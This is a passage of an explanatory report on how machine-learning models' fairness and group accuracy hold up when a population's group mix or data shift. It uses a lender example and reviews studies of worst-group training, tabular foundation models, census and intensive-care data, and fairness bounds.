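Sagawa and colleagues found that the remedy was to stop the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by strongly penalizing large parameters or ending training early. The table gives test accuracy on the worst-off group. Each group combines a label with an attribute, such as an image's background.

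| Data | Ordinary, full training | Worst-group, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Worst-group, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Early stopping made ordinary training much worse for the worst-off group on two of the datasets, so comparing the last two columns overstates the benefit of worst-group training. Worst-group training with early stopping still raised that group's accuracy by 12 to 47 points over the better ordinary result on each dataset. Its average accuracy was one to three points lower than that of ordinary training stopped at the same stage.

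### Worst-group training for tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a recent kind of neural network, already trained on many other tables, that a lender can use on its credit records without further training. The lender gives the model labelled records as context, and the model predicts a new record's label by comparing that record with them. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) studies how such models respond to a change in the group mix.

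They first bound how far any fixed model's overall risk can move:

$$|R_t(h)-R_s(h)|\le\Big(\tfrac12\sum_a|P_t(A=a)-P_s(A=a)|\Big)\Big(\max_aR_a(h)-\min_aR_a(h)\Big).$$

The first factor is the total variation distance between the two mixes, which is the share of the population that has moved from one group to another. The second is the gap between the highest and lowest group risks. With two groups, the bound is exact. For the lender's original model, a 30-point change in the mix multiplied by a 2.5-point gap gives the 0.75-point rise found earlier.

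They also prove that an unbalanced source can widen the gap. As one of two groups becomes more common in training, the other group's risk minus the first group's risk never falls. They state this for groups in which a misleading feature has opposite meanings, but this part of the proof assumes only that training minimises the average risk, so it holds for any two groups.

In a simulation, two of four groups supplied 90% of the records in the context given to the model TabPFN. For a typical record from a rare group, the model placed only 23% of its weight on context records from the same group. Kim and colleagues' method, DR-TFM, raised this to 56%. It retrains a small component that controls how the model weights the context. In TabPFN, this component has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the total.

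DR-TFM does not require group labels. One version clusters the training records with similar internal representations within each target label, then applies worst-group training to the clusters. Another generates predictions from the original model using several subsets of the context, then trains for the worst mixture of them.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, including Adult and a set of credit card defaults. They paired each attribute, such as sex, with the label to make four groups, and averaged the results over attributes and datasets.

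| Method | Uses true group labels | Mean accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | No | 73.75% | 47.94% |
| TabPFN with ordinary fine-tuning | No | 73.89% | 48.00% |
| DR-TFM, clusters | No | 79.31% | 72.57% |
| DR-TFM, mixtures | No | 79.12% | 69.31% |
| Group DRO on a standard network | Yes | 76.48% | 71.79% |
| TabICL with a balanced context | Yes | 80.05% | 72.00% |
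| DR-TFM, true groups | Yes | 79.26% | 73.66% |

TabICL, another tabular foundation model, had a worst-group accuracy of 47.52% without balancing. Balancing its context across groups, a form of reweighting, produced about the same improvement as worst-group training. A lender that records group membership may therefore not need worst-group training, which is more complicated.

The averages weight every group equally, so they do not measure how accurate the adapted models would be on a population that resembled the source. The groups are also defined partly by the label, so worst-group accuracy here is closer to a comparison of error rates than to a comparison of the group risks used in risk parity.

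Clusters may not match the groups that matter to the lender. In tests on income data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan, the cluster version raised average worst-group accuracy within states from 66.80% to 71.06%, but in Massachusetts worst-group accuracy fell from 77.02% to 70.93%. With true group labels, it rose to 79.27% there, which suggests that the cluster version had protected the wrong groups.

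## Do the assumptions hold in real data, and what happens when they fail?

Most of the experiments described so far created a shift by resampling or reweighting one dataset, which leaves the people in each group as they were. Researchers who compared real populations across American states, years and hospital wards found changes within groups too.

### How the group mix can change by itself

A pure change in group mix is easiest to guarantee when it comes from sampling. Suppose a lender trains on every past applicant from its smaller group but only a random quarter of those from the larger group. The training data then have the wrong group mix, but the applicants sampled from each group still represent that group, so distribution equality holds by design.

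Migration produces a pure change in group mix only if the newcomers resemble the existing members of their group. Barrainkua and colleagues cite the European Union, where refugees and internal migrants have changed the size of the non-native population. Suppose migration doubles the number of non-native applicants to a lender. The lender's model has a risk of 15% on the earlier applicants but 25% on the newcomers, because it cannot read their foreign credit records. Its risk for the whole non-native group then rises from 15% to 20%. A lender that opens a branch in a new region has the same problem, because the region may have different employers as well as a different group mix.

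Other events change the data within a group without changing the group's size. An advertising campaign may attract mainly the group's poorer members. If the lender starts to count a loan as defaulted when it is 30 days overdue instead of 90, the labels change even though people's behavior doesn't. A rise in interest rates can make people with the same credit file more likely to default. The lender's own model can also cause a shift. Chen and colleagues point out that people may improve their files to meet its requirements or stop applying. One event can cause several of these changes at once. For example, Schrouff and colleagues describe a new medical imaging device that produces different images and also reaches different patients.

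### Evidence from census records

Chen and colleagues used 1,599,229 census records, with ten features each, from all fifty states between 2014 and 2018 to predict incomes above $50,000. They ran a statistical test that scores each variable by how much it shifted between two populations.

Between states, race had a score of 0.255, sex and weekly working hours about 0.036 each, and type of employer 0.027. The income label scored only 0.0001. Within a state over time, the label scored 0.1 and every feature less than 0.01. Differences between states therefore looked more like covariate shift, and changes over time more like label shift. Scores for single variables cannot show whether the joint distribution stayed the same within each sex, but the changes in working hours and income give little reason to think it did.

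The fixed $50,000 cut-off may explain part of the change over time. As wages rise, more people with the same job and education earn above it. That changes $P(Y\mid X,A)$, so it would be concept shift, even if it resembles label shift in the scores.

Separating these possibilities requires comparing people who have the same features. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a model's loss of performance into a part due to changes in $X$ and a part due to changes in $Y$ given $X$, and demonstrates the method on models that predict employment from 2018 census data. Reweighting the existing data may help if hard cases have become more common, but if the same features now go with different outcomes, the developer may need to record a missing feature or collect new data from the target.

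*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) trained models on 20,000 Californians to predict who had public health insurance, then tested them on 5,000 people from each of eight states. The paper's method had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, in five states but not in Florida, Georgia or Texas, where public coverage was much less common. A likely reason is that those three states declined the expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, that California adopted, so people with the same income could be covered in one state but not in another.

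Methods that explicitly model the differences between states have also had trouble. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) used census income data to stress-test estimates carried over from one state to another. Its confidence intervals were much better than those of simpler weighting methods but still missed the true value too often for several target states, including California, New York and Tennessee. This agrees with the test of STABLE by Taturyan and colleagues, in which people of the same race differed between states in ways that affected predictions.

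### Evidence from hospitals

Schrouff and colleagues tested each part of the joint distribution separately for shift. They started with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. For each variable, they reweighted source and target records so that its causes had the same distribution in both, then checked whether the variable's own distribution still differed. When they split one dataset at random, the test gave a false alarm about 5% of the time, as intended. It also correctly identified shifts they had created.

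The American and Colombian skin-condition data differed in age mix, prevalence and images. The median ages were 40 and 44, respectively, and 3 of 27 diagnostic categories still differed in prevalence after the researchers controlled for age and sex. Both $P(Y\mid A)$ and $P(X\mid Y,A)$ had therefore changed, which violates distribution equality and the weaker condition that requires only $P(X\mid Y,A)$ to stay the same.

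Their other study used records from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The source was 17,641 patients in general intensive care units, and the target was 10,442 patients in two cardiac units. A model used each patient's first 24 hours of data to predict whether the stay would last more than three days.

The cardiac patients were older, and 65% of them were men, compared with 50% in the general units. But even compared with general patients of the same age and sex, they differed in their treatments and in how often they had five other illnesses. The accuracy gap between men and women rose from 1 to 2.7 percentage points. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both populations, but the model performed relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for that age group in the cardiac units.

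Enforcing fairness on the source data made the results less fair on the target data. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups. In the general units (the source), this reduced the violation to almost zero and the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units (the target), the violation rose from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap rose to 11.4 points.

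### What a lender can test

A lender with no target data can't test either assumption, because testing them requires comparing the source with the target. It can only argue that an assumption is plausible given what caused the shift, or check whether that assumption held between earlier years.

The features and group membership of new applicants are enough to refute distribution equality, even without labels. When $T=A$, the assumption requires $P_t(X\mid A)=P_s(X\mid A)$, so it is false if incomes within a group have fallen. It may still be false if the feature distributions match within each group, because people with the same features may now repay less often.

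Unlabelled data are a weaker test of loss equality. In the savings example, the share of the group with savings rose from 50% to 70%, yet every classifier kept its risk. But the features cannot change without limit. As before, let $m_1(x)$ and $m_0(x)$ be the shares of the group who have file $x$ and repay or default. Loss equality under zero-one loss, with all classifiers as candidates, fixes the difference $m_1(x)-m_0(x)$. The frequency of the file is the sum of the two shares, so it cannot be smaller than that difference:

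$$P_t(X=x\mid A=a)\ge |m_1(x)-m_0(x)|.$$

The amount by which all the files together can shrink is

$$\sum_x\big(P_s(X=x\mid A=a)-|m_1(x)-m_0(x)|\big)=2\sum_x\min\big(m_1(x),m_0(x)\big)=2R^*_a,$$

where $R^*_a$ is the lowest risk that any classifier can achieve on the group. Loss equality is therefore false if more than $2R^*_a$ of the group has moved from some files to others. The lender's model has a risk of 15% on the smaller group, so $R^*_a$ is at most 15% and the limit at most 30%. If less than that has moved, unlabelled data may leave the question open. With a narrower set of candidate models, even a larger move may be compatible with loss equality.

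The lender can also use unlabelled data to check a consequence of the version of loss equality that conditions on the label. If the features of repayers and defaulters are each distributed as before, the group's new feature distribution must be a mixture of the two old ones. In the savings example, 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters had savings in the source data. No repayment rate could mix these to give the 70% seen in the target data, so this version does not hold. The target risk estimates in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* depend on the same condition, so a lender that cannot find a suitable mixture should not rely on them.

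Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first model's errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tested this on census data from the fifty states and Puerto Rico. For each place, the researchers trained an income model and an error predictor on 2014 data, then monitored them on 250 datasets, one for each of the other 50 places in each of five years. An error predictor can detect that difficult files have become more common. But it always assigns the same expected error to the same file, so it would miss a drop in how often people with that file repay.

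With labels from the target, the lender can measure a given model's risk in each group directly. Measuring a 15% risk to within two points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,200 labelled applicants from the group. This checks only that model, not every candidate. The lender also sees repayment only for the people it approves, so it would need to approve a random sample of the others to measure the risk among all applicants.

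Failing to find a difference does not establish that there is none. Schrouff and colleagues advise using their tests to find potential problems, not to certify which parts of the data have stayed the same.

### When loss equality is only roughly true

Suppose that each group's risk changes by at most $\varepsilon$ for every candidate model. If the lender knows the target shares $q_a$, its forecast of overall risk is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$:

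$$\Big|\sum_a q_aR_{t,a}-\sum_a q_aR_{s,a}\Big|\le\sum_a q_a\,|R_{t,a}-R_{s,a}|\le\varepsilon.$$

The gap between two groups can change by twice as much:

$$\big|(R_{t,1}-R_{t,0})-(R_{s,1}-R_{s,0})\big|\le|R_{t,1}-R_{s,1}|+|R_{t,0}-R_{s,0}|\le2\varepsilon.$$

It changes by the full $2\varepsilon$ when one group's risk rises by $\varepsilon$ and the other's falls by $\varepsilon$.

A comparison of two models can also be wrong by $2\varepsilon$, because the forecast may be too high for one and too low for the other. In the earlier example with an even group mix, the fair model had a risk of 18% and the unconstrained model 20%, so the fair model is certain to remain better only if $\varepsilon$ is below one percentage point. In Maity and colleagues' COMPAS test, the constraint improved accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, so changes of 0.9 points within the combinations of group and label could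 cancel the benefit.

The same inequality, used in reverse, gives a lower bound on how badly loss equality failed in the medical studies. In the skin-condition study, the largest accuracy gap between age groups rose by 11.8 points, so, apart from sampling error, accuracy must have changed by at least 5.9 points for at least one age group. After the fairness adjustment in the intensive care study, the corresponding minimum was 5.3 points.

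Bounding the change in approval rates requires a limit on how far the distribution itself moves. If at most $\varepsilon$ of a group's joint distribution of features and labels has moved, its approval rate and risk each change by at most $\varepsilon$. Its true positive rate can change by up to $\varepsilon/p$, where $p$ is the group's prevalence on the source, because the whole shift may fall on the repayers. Equality of opportunity, which compares true positive rates, is therefore fragile when positives are rare. A two-point shift could change the true positive rate by up to 4 points in a group where half repay, and by up to 20 points where a tenth do.

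### Limiting how far each group can move

Chen and colleagues let the distribution of features and labels within each group change up to a limit, rather than assuming it stays the same. The user chooses a measure of distance between distributions and states how far each group's distribution might move. The framework then takes the worst disparity among all target populations within those limits. The mix of groups may still change freely.

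The worst case is hard to calculate in general, so they derived the simpler bounds for covariate shift and label shift described earlier. The user still has to say how large the shift could be. On census data from different states, the covariate-shift bound for approval rates was useful for only some approval thresholds. The corresponding bound for equalized odds stayed above the actual violation and was tightest near the thresholds that gave accurate predictions.

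They also apply the covariate-shift bound to applicants who try to qualify. Suppose that credit scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lender approves everyone above 0.5, and people less than 0.1 below that threshold try to raise their scores. Those closest to it are most likely to succeed, and half succeed overall. This raises the group's approval rate by 5 points, while the general bound allows 12.9. (A simplified formula in the paper allows only 1.7 points because it omits a square root, so it is not a valid bound here.)

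Chen and colleagues say that if both the features and the repayment rates change, a user cannot apply one bound after the other without more information about the distributions in between.

### Letting people's features move

*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) limits how far people's features can move. It measures this with the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into another. An audit finds the largest fairness gap a model could have on any population within distance $\delta$ of the source.

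The audit assigns an infinite cost to changing a person's group or label, so every population in it has the same group mix and the same prevalence in each group. Only the distribution of features within each combination of group and label can change. The audit's certificate therefore does not cover a demographic shift with $T=A$ or a change in repayment rates.

In the strictest version, no individual's features can move by more than $\delta$. The worst case then has an exact formula. For demographic parity, the gap in favour of group 0 can rise by

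$$P(\text{refused, within }\delta\text{ of approval}\mid A=0)+P(\text{approved, within }\delta\text{ of refusal}\mid A=1).$$

If 4% of group 0 are just below the approval boundary and 5% of group 1 are just above it, the gap can rise by 9 percentage points.

Ehyaei and colleagues also give a simpler condition that is sufficient but can be very loose. It divides the share of all applicants near the boundary by the smaller group's share of the population. If 10% of each group are near the boundary and the smaller group supplies 20% of applicants, this condition allows a rise of 50 points, while the exact formula allows at most 20.

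A less strict version limits the average movement, so some people can move further than others. In the worst case, the people who cross the boundary are those who need to move least to do so, and a computer can find them by sorting. If the limit is on the average squared movement and some applicants are arbitrarily close to the boundary, the possible rise is roughly proportional to $\delta^{2/3}$ when $\delta$ is small. Cutting $\delta$ to an eighth then cuts the possible rise only to about a quarter.

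The authors prove that, with enough data and a large enough $\delta$, the audit's estimate is very likely to be at least as high as the gap in the population behind the sample. They tested this on home equity loan applications by drawing 1,000 records, training a classifier and computing the worst-case estimate with $\delta=0.01$. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimate usually exceeded the gap in the full dataset. But the sample and the full dataset came from the same population, so the experiment tested protection against sampling error, not against a real shift.

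### Making predictions consistent

In *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, An, Ding and colleagues (2022) use "subpopulation shift" differently from Maity and colleagues. They assume that a set of underlying factors, including group and label, generates each person's features. This process is the same in the source and target, and every value of each factor occurs in both, but the proportions change. Loss equality within the protected groups can therefore fail, as it did when applicants moved to the towns. In demographic shift's terms, $T$ is the combination of all the factors, including unrecorded ones.

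One proposal is that a model that satisfies equalized odds at every value of a factor will still satisfy it when that factor's proportions change. This also requires the factor to have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label. Among applicants who would repay, suppose a model approves 90% of those in towns and 70% of those in the countryside, whatever their group. If 80% of these applicants in one group live in towns and only 20% in the other do, the groups' overall true positive rates are 86% and 74%.

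For unknown factors, An and colleagues use transformations that should not affect the answer, such as cropping a photograph. A teacher model labels the unlabelled source and target examples, and a new model learns to give the same answer before and after the transformation. The method balances this training across groups so that the model does not become consistent for only some of them. It assumes that transformations connect source and target examples with the same group and label, so that correct labels can spread between them.

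Their theorem bounds the equalized-odds gap, averaged over the two labels, by

$$\frac{2}{c-1}\Big(\gamma+\mu+c\max_{a,y}R_{a,y}\Big).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest difference in the teacher's error rate between combinations of group and label, $\mu$ is the permitted disagreement with the teacher, and $R_{a,y}$ is the share of a combination's examples on which the new model's prediction is inconsistent. The number $c$ is larger when the teacher is more accurate and the examples are better connected. With $c=10$ and $\gamma=\mu=5\%$, the bound is 4.4 points when inconsistency is 1% and 13.3 points when it is 5%.

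The theorem applies to an equal mixture of source and target, so the gap on the target alone can be larger. If the mixture's gap is at most 4.4 points and the source's gap is 2 points, the target's gap could be as large as 10.9. The lender also cannot verify the teacher's error rates on the target without target labels.

The method was tested by training a gender classifier on one collection of face photographs and applying it to another, with race as the protected attribute.

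| Training method | Source accuracy | Source equalized-odds gap | Target accuracy | Target equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 4.8 points | 74.5% | 9.9 points |
| Fair on the source | 93.2% | 2.4 points | 74.4% | 9.8 points |
| Fair on the source, with ordinary consistency training | 96.6% | 2.2 points | 83.9% | 9.3 points |
| Fair on the source, with balanced consistency training | 96.1% | 2.6 points | 85.5% | 5.7 points |

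Fair training halved the gap on the source but barely changed it on the target. Ordinary consistency training improved target accuracy by more than 9 points but left most of the gap in place. Balancing consistency training across groups reduced the gap, but the gap was still more than twice as large as on the source.

When An and colleagues trained an income model on Californian census data, the method also reduced unfairness in most states. But it is harder to apply to census records than to photographs, because a small random change to someone's age or working hours may describe a different person, whereas cropping a photograph leaves the person unchanged.

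### Why groups differ in the first place

To decide which assumption is plausible, we need some idea of why a model performs unequally across groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* shows that even the best possible predictor generally performs differently across groups when their data differ. An accuracy gap therefore does not prove that the developer collected too little data from one group.

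Suppose a lender's files are either clear or mixed, and its model has a risk of 5% on clear files and 30% on mixed ones. If 70% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller group have clear files, the larger group's risk is 12.5% and the smaller group's is 22.5%. The paper's method would reweight the whole population to match the smaller group's share of clear files, then compare the resulting risk with that group's actual risk. Both are 22.5%, so the difference in files explains the gap. A change in only the relative sizes of the groups would not change either group's risk, but a change in the share of clear files within a group would.

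If the groups differ only in prevalence, reweighting by label explains the gap for a model that does not use group membership, so it is natural to consider the version of loss equality that conditions on the label. If an unrecorded factor, such as job security, makes applicants with the same file riskier in one group, neither adjustment is enough in general. Group risks would then carry over only if that factor had the same distribution within each group in the source and target data, or if the lender started recording it.

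Selection can also distort the comparison between groups. If whether people enter the data depends only on their features or group, the best model that uses both features and group still works for the full population. But if entry depends on both group and label, as in the archive that is missing repayers from the smaller group, the same predicted probability can mean different chances of repayment in the two groups.

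The authors applied their method to two census tasks, with race and ethnicity as the groups. Differences in features explained more of the performance gaps in predicting income than in predicting public health coverage. For coverage, adding group membership improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people with the same recorded features had different chances of coverage.

A poor model can make this analysis misleading. If people with the same file repay at the same rate in both groups, a model that ignores group membership will be equally wrong about that file in both. Reweighting by features will then explain the gap completely, even if the model is bad at predicting the files common in the smaller group and a better model would have closed the gap. A lender can look for such errors by fitting a separate model to each group. In the income task, separate models corrected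 inaccurate probabilities for people in the "Other" racial category, but a single model given everyone's race did not.
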